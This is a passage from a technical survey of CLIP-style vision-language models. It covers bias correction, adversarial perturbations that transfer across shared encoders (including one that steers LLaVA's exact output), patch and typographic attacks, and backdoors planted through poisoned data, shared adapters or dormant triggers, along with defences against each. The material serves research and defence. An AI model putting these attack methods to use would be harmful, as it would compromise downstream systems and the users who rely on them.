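
$$L_{\text{prompt}} = -L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{con}}$$

where $L_{\text{con}}$ is CLIP's contrastive loss on ordinary captioned photos and λ sets its weight. The contrastive loss is necessary because the easiest way to defeat the adversary is to give every photo the same similarity, which would make CLIP useless.

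With the adversarial loss alone, MaxSkew for gender fell from 0.233 to 0.073, but the right photo for a caption was among CLIP's top five results only 64.2% of the time, down from 85.9%. With both losses, MaxSkew fell to 0.113, equivalent to search results going from about 63% one gender to 56%. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, and the retrieval score rose to 88.5%, probably because the extra captioned photos came from the same collection as the test photos.

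The correction doesn't always carry over to new photos. Training the vectors with the adversary on one face dataset, FairFace, reduced MaxSkew on FairFace by 69%, but training them on a smaller dataset, UTKFace, reduced it by only 8%.

A simpler approach needs no training. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) uses prompts that mention a group, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", to find the direction in which gender changes the text embedding. In its basic form, with b as a vector of length 1 in that direction, the correction is

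$$v' = v - (v\cdot b)\,b$$

This projection removes the part of the text embedding v that points along b. The full method also adjusts the projection so that descriptions differing only in the group have similar embeddings. The method works for image generators as well as for CLIP, since both use text embeddings.

Both methods correct only the text side, but much of CLIP's bias may be in the image encoder. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) found that debiasing the image encoder alone reduced CLIP's gender gap about as much as debiasing the whole model. In PaliGemma 2, a newer model from Google, however, the text side was the main source of bias.

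The parts of CLIP's image encoder responsible for social bias are hard to find. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) identified four attention heads linked to gender bias in how CLIP assigns people to 42 professions. Switching off these heads reduced the bias from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching off random heads in the same layers didn't have this effect. Because the reduction was so small, most of the gender bias must lie elsewhere in the model. The results for age were weaker and less consistent.

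Recent methods haven't clearly improved on earlier ones. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) presents a method that can correct either encoder without training on group labels, but it reduces MaxSkew about as much as the best earlier methods. Correcting both encoders at once gave results between those from correcting each alone.

### Debiased CLIP models after tuning

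Researchers usually test debiasing only on the base model, but many people will tune that model afterwards. *AdFair-CLIP* (Yi, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few papers to compare results before and after tuning, using CLIP models trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports. It tests three debiasing methods. The first is Berg and colleagues' learned prompts, and the second, FairCLIP, adjusts the similarities between images and texts during training. The paper's own method, AdFair-CLIP, also uses an adversary, but this one is trained to predict a patient's race or gender from the encoders' internal features, and training changes the encoders to prevent it.

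The table shows how much each method improved fairness between racial groups compared with plain CLIP, averaged over five measures. The middle column gives results for a linear classifier trained on the frozen image encoder. The last column uses the same setup, but with an encoder trained on X-rays from a different hospital.

| Debiasing method | No tuning | Classifier trained, same X-ray collection | Classifier trained, encoder from another hospital |
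|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompts | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| FairCLIP | 34% | 27% | 14% |
| AdFair-CLIP | 54% | 44% | 32% |

The learned prompts have no effect on the new classifier because it uses only image embeddings, which prompt debiasing doesn't change. With any other correction on the text side, including the projection method, a classifier trained on the "debiased" CLIP would likewise give the same results as one trained on the original.

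Yi and colleagues emphasise FairCLIP's fall from 34% to 14%, but the middle column, worked out from their detailed results, shows that training a classifier accounts for only about a third of it, and the rest appeared when the pretraining data changed. The figures are imprecise because the test set has only 450 images. If the three racial groups are equal in size, a two-percentage-point difference between them corresponds to three X-rays. Even so, the order of the methods makes sense, because debiasing can survive only if it changes a part of the model that the adapted version still uses.

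### Debiased image generators after customisation

In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) debiased the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then tuned it for unrelated purposes. The debiasing method, Unified Concept Editing, directly recalculates the attention matrices that process the prompt, so that "CEO" or "housekeeper" produces men and women about equally often. Some tuning runs used 1,220 captioned anime images and either full fine-tuning, LoRA or DoRA (a variant of LoRA that learns the size and direction of a weight change separately). Others used DreamBooth to teach the model individual objects and pets.

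The paper uses 30 generated images for each of six professions. It describes its scores as distances from an even split, but many are above 0.5, the largest possible distance. They look more like the share of images showing the gender that the stereotype favours, so 0.5 would be balanced. The table shows two of the professions and, on this reading, the average distance from 0.5 across all six.

| Tuning | CEO, original base | CEO, debiased base | Farmer, original base | Farmer, debiased base | Average distance from 0.5, original base | Average distance from 0.5, debiased base |
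|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| DoRA | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| LoRA | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| DreamBooth | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The results for the original base model are direct evidence of bias transfer. After tuning on anime or on pictures of dogs and backpacks, the model still showed nearly the same imbalance between men and women in most professions. The new images changed the style or added a subject, but they contained little that would change the gender of the CEOs the model generates.

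Most of the debiasing appears to survive tuning, although He and colleagues conclude that all four methods weaken it. With 30 images per profession, even a perfectly balanced generator would show an average distance of about 0.07 by chance. The values for DoRA and DreamBooth, both 0.10, are close to that. Full fine-tuning and LoRA probably brought back some imbalance, but less than half of the original amount.

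Adaptation sometimes created a new imbalance instead of restoring the original one. LoRA's largest change was for teachers, whose score fell from 0.53 to 0.24. The original model had scored 0.56, so the new imbalance was in the opposite direction, perhaps because of the people in the anime images.

These results may not fully apply to ordinary customisation, for two reasons. First, He and colleagues applied LoRA only to the text encoder, whereas people usually apply it to the U-Net's attention layers, where it would alter the same computation as the debiasing edit. Second, the DreamBooth photos contained no people. Training DreamBooth on four photos of one man might change the results for "CEO" much more.

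In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 generators and found that those tuned for art and anime styles were more skewed than general-purpose ones, which had become less biased over time. However, their scores measure things like unrequested objects in a picture, not how it represents people. Because they didn't compare each tuned model with its own base, their results also can't show how much of the skew came from tuning.

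Short test prompts can also miss bias that appears with the longer prompts people write. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) used a language model to search for ordinary phrases that make an image generator's output more skewed. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men in the images from 65% to 95%.

Anyone who customises a debiased generator should retest it afterwards with realistic prompts and enough images. With 30 images per prompt, the measured share of women can easily be off by 18 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 5 points with 400 images.

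## Adversarial examples that work across models built on the same encoder

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model errs. Let L be a loss that grows as the model's answer for an image x gets further from the correct label y. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes this loss as large as possible within a bound ε:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

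The bound applies to each colour value separately. A pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, so at a bound of 4/255 each value can rise or fall by at most 4. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and say that a user paying close attention might notice changes of 4/255.

Such small changes can work because there are so many of them. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 colour values. Suppose the image's cosine similarity in CLIP is 0.25 with "cat" and 0.24 with "lynx". If changing each value shifts the difference by only a ten-millionth in favour of "lynx", changing all of them shifts it by about 0.015, which is enough to change CLIP's answer to "lynx".

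Unmodified CLIP has almost no resistance to adversarial perturbations. Using perturbations bounded by 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the average accuracy of its ViT-L/14 model on 13 datasets from 73.1% to 0.0%.

### What an attacker gains from a public encoder

Finding a good perturbation δ usually requires the model's weights. Many adapted models consist of a public, frozen encoder f and a private part h, so their output is h(f(x)). An attacker who knows nothing about h can still compute f(x + δ) and look for a δ that moves the embedding far from f(x). Any h then receives an embedding that no longer describes the picture.

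LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two chatbots that accept pictures, use different language models but the same frozen CLIP encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to fool one chatbot and then gave them to the other, with a bound of 4/255. Images made for OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, and images made for LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3. (The score, CIDEr, measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100.)

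An attacker with full access to LLaVA can choose its exact words. In one test, all 150 attempts made it output one of six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, by changing each pixel value in the image by at most 2/255 of its range.

These attacks don't affect ordinary text-to-image generation with Stable Diffusion, which doesn't use CLIP's image encoder.

### X-Transfer's single perturbation

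The two chatbots share identical encoder weights, and each altered image needed its own δ. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) instead computed a single perturbation that can be added to any image, then tested it on encoders they hadn't used to compute it.

X-Transfer requires only that the attacker can download public CLIP-style encoders. It searches for a perturbation that changes image embeddings as much as possible, on average, across many images and encoders. Each step used only a quarter of a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders, mainly those that the perturbation was fooling least. The perturbation was bounded at 12/255, three times the level that an attentive viewer might notice.

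Huang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of the original score that the model loses, so a fall in accuracy from 70% to 35% counts as 50%. Across nine unseen encoders and eight datasets, the success rate averaged 69.2% with a pool of 16 encoders, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. The best earlier method reached 51.6%. With the largest pool, the rate ranged from 57.1% on STL10, a set of images of common animals and vehicles, to 97.8% on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images.

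Chatbots' scores fell less. With the largest pool, caption scores on the COCO photo collection fell by 64.1% for BLIP2, 53.3% for a small OpenFlamingo, 29.6% for LLaVA and 28.6% for MiniGPT-4. The images that Schlarmann and colleagues made for OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's caption score by 78% with a third of the perturbation bound, so having access to the exact encoder and making a separate change for each image still help the attacker a lot.

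A second version of X-Transfer pushes every image towards a description the attacker chooses. It works much like a planted trigger, except that the attacker doesn't need to tamper with training. When the target was a great white shark flying over a bridge, LLaVA said an image of a city at night showed a shark flying over the city. Most captions matched their targets only loosely, so this attack gives much less control than the one with full access to LLaVA.

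Adversarial examples made on a single encoder often fail on others. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, tested images altered to fool CLIP's ViT-B/32 model on CLIP models with other architectures. Even with a perturbation bound of 8/255, the other models kept at least 75% of their normal accuracy. X-Transfer does better partly because it uses many encoders, but even with one its success rate was 48.4%. It probably also benefits from a larger perturbation bound and from targeting the embedding instead of one wrong answer.

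### Attacks on CLIP's task-specific variants

Some adapted models change the encoder itself. DenseCLIP, for example, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder to find and outline objects. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks carry over between CLIP and such variants, with perturbations bounded at 8/255.

Adversarial images mostly did not transfer between CLIP and DenseCLIP, which are built on the same encoder. Images altered to attack CLIP reduced its rate of picking the right caption from 46.2% to 0.1%, but reduced DenseCLIP's detection score only from 24.0 to 20.3. With images that reduced DenseCLIP's score to 0, CLIP still picked the right caption 42.1% of the time.

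Liu and colleagues then computed part of each perturbation on DenseCLIP and a smaller part on CLIP. This reduced the detection score by 78.8% and the caption-matching score by 99.5%, though another table in the paper lists 89.8% for detection with the same settings. The same approach reduced the score of ZegCLIP, which labels every pixel in an image, by 74.9%.

The combined attack needs the variant's weights, so it doesn't show that someone with only the public CLIP can break a private, fine-tuned model. The weak transfer suggests that fine-tuning gives some accidental protection, which methods that freeze the image encoder, such as CoOp and CLIP-Adapter, lack. It is unclear whether a rank-2 LoRA update changes the encoder enough to provide similar protection.

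### TeCoA trains on altered images with labels

The standard defence is adversarial training, which shows the model altered images together with the right answers. Mao's group brought it to CLIP with a method called TeCoA, in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao and colleagues, 2022). For each labelled image, TeCoA first searches for the change that most reduces the probability of the correct class name. It then updates the image encoder to raise that probability, and repeats both steps throughout training:

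$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i+\delta_i)$$

The text encoder stays frozen. Accuracy on altered images rose by more than 31 percentage points, averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. The original version searched for each image alteration in only two steps. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that using ten steps, a different optimiser and fewer passes over the data gives better results.

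The added robustness comes with lower accuracy on ordinary images. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) compared several defences on 16 datasets, using CLIP's ViT-B/32 model and a perturbation bound of 2/255. TeCoA raised accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 26.3% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images ("clean" accuracy) from 65.6% to 49.2%.

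Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons why TeCoA damages models built on CLIP. First, it trains only against the names of ImageNet's classes, so nothing stops embeddings from moving in ways that hurt other classes. Second, its loss depends on cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, so training can change that length freely. This matters for LLaVA, which uses embeddings without rescaling them to length 1.

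### FARE keeps the original embeddings

FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues, uses no labels or text. It looks for the change that moves an image's embedding furthest from the one the original encoder $f_0$ gave the unaltered image. It then trains the new encoder $f_\theta$ to reduce that distance:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i) - f_0(x_i)\rVert_2^2$$

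Since δ = 0 is one of the permitted changes, this also keeps the embeddings of unaltered images close to the originals, including their length. A developer can then replace CLIP with the new encoder in an existing model without retraining the rest. Tuning takes two passes over ImageNet and uses about 0.2% of the computation that OpenAI used to train CLIP.

The team tested this by swapping encoders in LLaVA. The scores below are averages over two captioning and two question-answering tasks. The robust scores are for attacks at 2/255 by someone with full access.

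| LLaVA's image encoder | Clean score | Robust score |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 |

TeCoA also works as a replacement encoder, but it lowers the score on unaltered images by about three times as many points as FARE when both are trained at 2/255. Training at 4/255 improves robustness but lowers that score further. Even with FARE, LLaVA loses about half its score under attack. However, the attack that had controlled LLaVA's exact output failed in all 150 attempts at 2/255 with any of these four encoders.

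FARE moves embeddings further from the originals than its loss might suggest. Based on distances that Cui and colleagues report for the ViT-B/32 model, FARE turns the embedding of an unaltered image by about 23 degrees on average, and TeCoA by about 39. A turn of one degree in the wrong direction can change the model's answer, so most of this movement must be in directions that hardly affect the comparison with class names.

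Cui and colleagues' method, TRAG, uses this. It makes small changes to the word vectors of 1,000 class names and records the directions in which the text embeddings move. It then penalizes movement of the image embedding in those directions more than in others. TRAG turns clean embeddings further than FARE does, by about 28 degrees, but its average accuracy is higher, at 59.6% on clean images and 35.1% under attack, compared with 57.1% and 29.3% for FARE. In LLaVA, TRAG matched FARE's caption score on unaltered COCO photos and beat it slightly under attack, again without retraining LLaVA.

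Little of TRAG's lead comes from the new penalty. TRAG also trains on ImageNet's labels, as TeCoA does. When Cui and colleagues kept the labels but penalised movement equally in all directions, the encoder still scored 58.7% and 34.4%.

Accuracy can also fall much more on specialised images than it does on average. On EuroSAT, clean accuracy fell from 43.7% to 22.8% with TRAG and to 17.6% with FARE. A laboratory working with unusual images should therefore measure the drop in accuracy on its own data before switching encoders.

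### Adversarial prompt tuning

Another option is to keep both encoders frozen and learn a more robust prompt. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) describes the basic method, adversarial prompt tuning (APT), which is based on the finding that CLIP's robustness varies a lot with the prompt's wording. APT learns context vectors as CoOp does, but trains them on adversarial images.

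AdvPT, an early related method, improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that ImageNet accuracy with ViT-B/16 rose from 66.1% to 69.1% on clean images and from 6.6% to 19.9% under attack. On flowers, clean accuracy rose from 71.4% to 87.6%, and accuracy under attack rose from 6.4% to 37.4%. Clean accuracy can improve because the prompts also adapt CLIP to the dataset.

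But a learned text prompt protects only the classifier that uses it. The image encoder still produces the same shifted embeddings, so a chatbot or a second classifier built on it gets no protection. Like CoOp, APT also overfits, although it improves robustness on the classes in its training set (*Learning What Not to Learn*, 2026).

Later methods also add prompts on the image side. *MoAPT* (2025) lists FAP, which tunes prompts on both sides, and a version that learns its prompts at test time. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), FAP scores 55.2% on clean ImageNet images and 22.3% under attack, while the paper's method scores 66.0% and 58.4%. A gain that large needs to be confirmed with attacks designed specifically against the new method.

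### Borrowing robustness from an ordinary CLIP

Fu and colleagues based a defence, HPT-GPD, on the weak transfer of adversarial examples between architectures. If an image made to fool ViT-B/32 rarely fools ViT-B/16, then ViT-B/16 can act as a teacher without adversarial training of its own.

Training has two stages. In the first, at a low learning rate, the student receives altered images and learns to match the teacher's class probabilities for the unaltered versions. In the second, at a much higher rate, both models receive the altered image, and the student again learns to match the teacher. Before each pass over the data, Fu and colleagues average the student's weights equally with those from the first stage, which limits the loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

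At a bound of 1/255, HPT-GPD scored 57.8% on clean images and 35.2% under attack, compared with 47.0% and 27.0% for TeCoA. But the attack, a ten-step search called PGD-10, was fairly weak, since even plain CLIP scored 17.4% under it. Under AutoAttack, a stronger standard test, HPT-GPD fell to 11.4% and plain CLIP to 1.7%. FARE scored 38.7% in Cui and colleagues' tests, which used similarly strong attacks at the same bound. The comparison is rough because Cui and colleagues' encoder was tuned on ImageNet and Fu and colleagues' on a much smaller dataset, but the gap is large.

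Scores in the table below are comparable only within the same test. The last column shows whether a developer can swap the encoder into an existing chatbot without retraining the rest.

| Test | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Replaces the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 datasets, 2/255, strong attacks | Plain CLIP | 65.6 | 0.4 | |
| 16 datasets, 2/255, strong attacks | TeCoA | 49.2 | 26.3 | yes, with a large loss of quality |
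| 16 datasets, 2/255, strong attacks | FARE | 57.1 | 29.3 | yes |
| 16 datasets, 2/255, strong attacks | TRAG | 59.6 | 35.1 | yes |
| ImageNet, PGD | Plain CLIP | 66.1 | 6.6 | |
| ImageNet, PGD | AdvPT | 69.1 | 19.9 | no |
| 16 datasets, 1/255, PGD-10 | Plain CLIP | 59.9 | 17.4 | |
| 16 datasets, 1/255, PGD-10 | HPT-GPD | 57.8 | 35.2 | not tested |
| 16 datasets, 1/255, AutoAttack | HPT-GPD | 57.8 | 11.4 | not tested |

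### Patches and written words

All these defences train against small changes to many pixels. Huang and colleagues found that X-Transfer's perturbation succeeded only 13.4% of the time against FARE encoders and 6.6% against TeCoA encoders. They then tried a patch, which can change pixels by any amount but covers only part of the image. It succeeded about 96% of the time against both, the same as against plain CLIP. This may exaggerate the danger, because the researchers penalised size least for their strongest patches, and a large enough patch hides the picture.

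Written words can have a similar effect, and the attacker doesn't have to compute anything. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. Captions on the web often repeat words visible in the picture, so CLIP's training rewards reading them. Newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 also learn by matching images with captions and probably still make this mistake, though how often is uncertain. Training on pixel changes of 2/255 is unlikely to prevent it, because black ink on white paper can change a pixel by up to 255/255.

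## Backdoors planted in base models and shared adapters

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. For example, a backdoored CLIP might label most photos correctly but label any photo containing a faint pattern "banana", whatever it shows. Unlike adversarial examples, which exploit weaknesses nobody planted, a backdoor requires the attacker to have influenced the model's training or the files a user downloads.

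The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the result the attacker chose. A backdoor usually leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs about the same, so a standard accuracy test won't reveal it.

### Where a backdoor can enter

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a base model by poisoning its pretraining data. CLIP learned from image-text pairs on the web, where anyone can post a picture with a misleading caption. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, noted that most earlier poisoning attacks required access to curated datasets, which is hard to get, and showed that poisoning also works on uncurated ones. According to a review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), Carlini and Terzis needed to poison less than 0.1% of the training data, or fewer than 3,000 pairs in a dataset of 3 million.

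Many later experiments imitate this on a smaller scale by continuing to train OpenAI's finished CLIP on 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of them poisoned (0.3%). A backdoor from a short final round of training may be easier or harder to remove than one learned during pretraining, so these experiments are only a rough guide to the effects of poisoning a web dataset.

An attacker can also alter a finished encoder and publish its weights. Users can guard against altered copies by checking that a file matches the original developer's, but this doesn't help if the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data. The backdoor can spread to models that use the encoder. In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) put a backdoored CLIP into the chatbot LLaVA. LLaVA then mentioned the attacker's chosen object in 95% of its captions for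 images containing the trigger.

A prompt or LoRA file made by someone else can carry a backdoor even when the base model is clean. A company that pays a provider to tune CLIP receives a learned prompt that nobody can read. People also routinely download LoRA files from strangers. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 count by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which found that more than 70% of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints were based on LoRA.

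### Why tuning erases some backdoors and not others

Clean tuning data contains no triggers, so nothing in the loss directly penalises the backdoor. Whether it survives depends on what tuning happens to change. Suppose a linear encoder B feeds a classifier that gives class k the score $v_k^\top Bx$. A trigger δ changes that score by

$$v_k^\top B(x+\delta) - v_k^\top Bx = v_k^\top B\delta$$

If δ is perpendicular to every tuning image, tuning doesn't change Bδ, for the same reason that it leaves features distorted on unfamiliar images. But tuning changes the classifier weights $v_k$, and the backdoor still works only if the new $v_k$ points in roughly the same direction as Bδ. In a real network, the encoder processes the trigger and ordinary images with the same weights, so full fine-tuning also changes its response to the trigger by accident.

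The table shows the attack success rates of five published backdoors before and after two kinds of tuning. In *Neural Antidote*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the whole ResNet-50 version of CLIP on clean captioned images. Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder of the ViT-B/32 version and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings.

| Backdoor | Before full fine-tuning | After | Before training a linear classifier | After |
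|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSBA | 41.66 | 1.72 | 60.01 | 0.08 |
| Blended | 97.61 | 19.72 | 98.52 | 5.52 |
| BadNet | 96.51 | 43.52 | 82.69 | 3.05 |
| WaNet | 86.00 | 48.50 | 87.18 | 0.65 |
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 95.68 | 99.83 | 99.70 |

The new linear classifier nearly eliminated four of the backdoors, although the encoder hadn't changed. Full fine-tuning changed far more weights but left more of the backdoor in place. This is probably because the fine-tuned model still compares images with class names, and the poisoned captions had linked the trigger to a class name.

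Neither kind of tuning removed the BadCLIP backdoor, which moves the embeddings of triggered images close to those of real images of the target class. If the target class is banana, a classifier that learns to recognise real bananas will tend to label the triggered images as bananas too.

### A backdoor that stays dormant until tuning

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) tests a backdoor that has little effect in the published encoder but becomes active when a user tunes that encoder on clean data. The attacker has no access to the user's data or training. Earlier attacks of this kind relied on the user freezing part of the encoder or choosing a task similar to pretraining. The success rate of one such attack, Latent Backdoor, fell from 99% to 0% when users tuned all the layers.

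The experiments covered four encoders: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2 (which learned from images without captions). They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for pretraining and four other datasets for the new tasks: house numbers (SVHN), two collections of overhead images (RESISC and UC Merced), and tissue slides with or without tumours (Camelyon17). The table shows results with full fine-tuning.

| Encoder | New task | Attack success before tuning | Attack success after tuning | Clean accuracy after tuning |
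|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | 7.24 | 54.10 | 97.37 |
| ResNet-50 | RESISC | 0.01 | 87.05 | 92.87 |
| CLIP | RESISC | 6.11 | 60.41 | 95.10 |
| ResNet-50 | Camelyon17 | 57.63 | 97.78 | 99.15 |
| CLIP | Camelyon17 | 12.90 | 73.30 | 99.27 |

These rates include images that already belong to the attacker's target class. For Camelyon17 the target was "no tumour", which is the right answer for about half of the slides, so a rate of 50% would mean that the trigger had no effect. CLIP's 73% therefore means that a little under half of the tumour slides were labelled "no tumour". ResNet-50's 58% before tuning is close to chance.

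CLIP resisted the attack better than ResNet-50 on both tasks, though its results on RESISC varied a lot between runs. After tuning on RESISC, ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.6% to 29.0%, while CLIP's fell only from 85.6% to 85.2%. This suggests that CLIP's features changed less, which casts doubt on Jin and colleagues' suggestion that CLIP resisted better because its features shift more during clean tuning. The CLIP model tested was an image encoder already fine-tuned on ImageNet, with an ordinary classifier in place of the text encoder, so the results may not apply to CLIP as most people use it.

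The attack's main limit is that the attacker must anticipate the user's task and target class well enough to collect similar images. In an attack prepared for house numbers, the trigger made the tuned model classify 45% of the images from other classes as the target class when the user tuned on house numbers, but 0.04% when the user tuned on handwritten digits.

A smaller mismatch gave much less protection. When the attack was prepared on RESISC and the user tuned on UC Merced, the success rate was 94% for ResNet-50, 61% for CLIP and 56% for DINOv2. Both datasets contain the target class, "parking lot". A hospital that tunes an encoder to find tumours may therefore be an easier target than a laboratory with an unusual set of cell types, because an attacker can guess the hospital's classes.

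The backdoor still succeeded 55% of the time when the user tuned on about 200 times as many images as the attacker had. The rate was also 55% in a single run with LoRA on ResNet-18. Jin and colleagues didn't test prompt tuning, and they haven't established why clean tuning activates the backdoor.

### Finding a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger

Defenders can use trigger reconstruction to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. For each class, they search for a single change that makes the model assign many unrelated images to that class. Such a change is hard to find for any class in a clean model, but in a backdoored model it should be much easier to find for the attacker's target class than for the others.

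Neural Cleanse, from 2019, searches for a small patch, so it tends to miss a faint trigger that covers the whole image. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, search for exactly that kind of trigger. For each class c, their method finds the δ that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\ell_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}\ell_k(x+\delta)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 4/255$$

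Here $\ell_k$ is the image's cosine similarity with class k, and D is a set of 1,000 unlabelled images that show none of the classes. A class scores higher if its δ works on many other images and if the loss became very low. CLIP-Inspector flags the model if one class scores at least two standard deviations above the average.

The method is mainly for models tuned with CoCoOp, in which a small network adjusts the prompt to each image. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in that network and leave both encoders untouched, so methods that inspect the encoders find nothing. One such attack, which shares the name BadCLIP with another attack, succeeds more than 99% of the time.

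Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 10 clean models and 40 backdoored ones. It classified 47 of the 50 correctly, missing two backdoored models and flagging one clean one. It scored 0.973 for separating the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neural Cleanse scored 0.495, and a similar method, Pixel Backdoor, scored 0.687. Checking 50 classes takes less than an hour on one A100.

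The reconstructed trigger can also help repair the model. The defender adds it to some labelled images and tunes the model to give the correct answers. Averaged over five attacks, this reduced attack success from 84.37% to 6.10%, and clean accuracy went from 80.61% to 80.82%. One of the five attacks was designed to evade CLIP-Inspector. It made the reconstructed triggers less effective, but CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors reliably.

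At its default threshold of 2, the scoring rule cannot flag a model with fewer than five classes, because among K classes no score can be more than $\sqrt{K-1}$ standard deviations above the average. This could matter to small laboratories, since a backdoored tumour detector with two classes would always pass. Adding unrelated class names to the comparison would probably fix this for a prompt-tuned CLIP, but a classifier with two fixed outputs would need a different rule.

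CLIP-Inspector also assumes that the trigger is a small change to the pixels. Jindal and colleagues state that nobody had yet shown that triggers based on an image's meaning work on CLIP, but *C² Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) had done so. Its trigger is ordinary content such as water, so the model might label a duck on a lake as a boat. The attacker needs control over training but doesn't alter any pictures, so there is no pixel pattern to reconstruct.

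Visible triggers are easier to find. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) compares the objects that a poisoned CLIP model identifies in a picture with those that a segmentation model identifies. This comparison detected 87% to 90% of triggers.

### Repairing CLIP with learned prompts

Kong and colleagues repair CLIP by learning new text prompts, with four context vectors for each class. For each clean training image, their method finds a small change that pushes the embedding towards another class, as a trigger would. It then trains the prompts to classify both the original and the altered image correctly. Across seven attacks, average attack success fell from 85.17% to 0.39%, while clean accuracy went from 58.87% to 58.86%. The method also reduced the success of the BadCLIP attack that had survived both kinds of tuning from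 98.81% to 0.54%.

As with adversarial prompt tuning, this doesn't protect other models that use the same image encoder, which still contains the backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues instead add trainable vectors to the deeper layers of the image encoder, a form of visual prompt tuning. Their loss combines the usual cross-entropy with a penalty for resembling the original features:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\cos(\tilde c_d, c_d)$$

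where $c_d$ and $\tilde c_d$ are the image's summary vectors at layer d without and with the prompts, and n is the number of layers. This is the opposite of PromptSRC's penalty, which keeps features close to the original. The idea is that the encoder will keep only the features it needs for the task and ignore everything else, including the trigger.

With 16 clean images per class, BadCLIP's success rate fell from 99.83% to 2.76%, and clean accuracy rose from 61.33% to 61.81%. CleanCLIP, an earlier defence that fine-tunes the whole model, had reduced the attack's success rate only to 89.70%. In LLaVA, the share of triggered captions that mentioned the target fell from 95% to 0%.

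The repair reduces accuracy on images unlike the tuning set, as one would expect from discarding features. After repair on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 57.4% on paintings and other renditions (ImageNet-R) and from 30.8% to 16.8% on ImageNet-A. LLaVA's caption quality score also fell, from 6.22 to 4.51.

### Which defences worked against the dormant backdoor

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences against their own attack, and six failed or had unacceptable side effects. Neural Cleanse flagged only one of five tuned models and didn't identify the right target class. DECREE, which reconstructs triggers from the encoder alone, flagged none.

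The table compares the other five with the two prompt-based repairs, which Jin and colleagues didn't test.

| Defence | Backdoor and model | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector's repair | five attacks, prompt-tuned CLIP | 84.37 | 6.10 | 80.61 | 80.82 |
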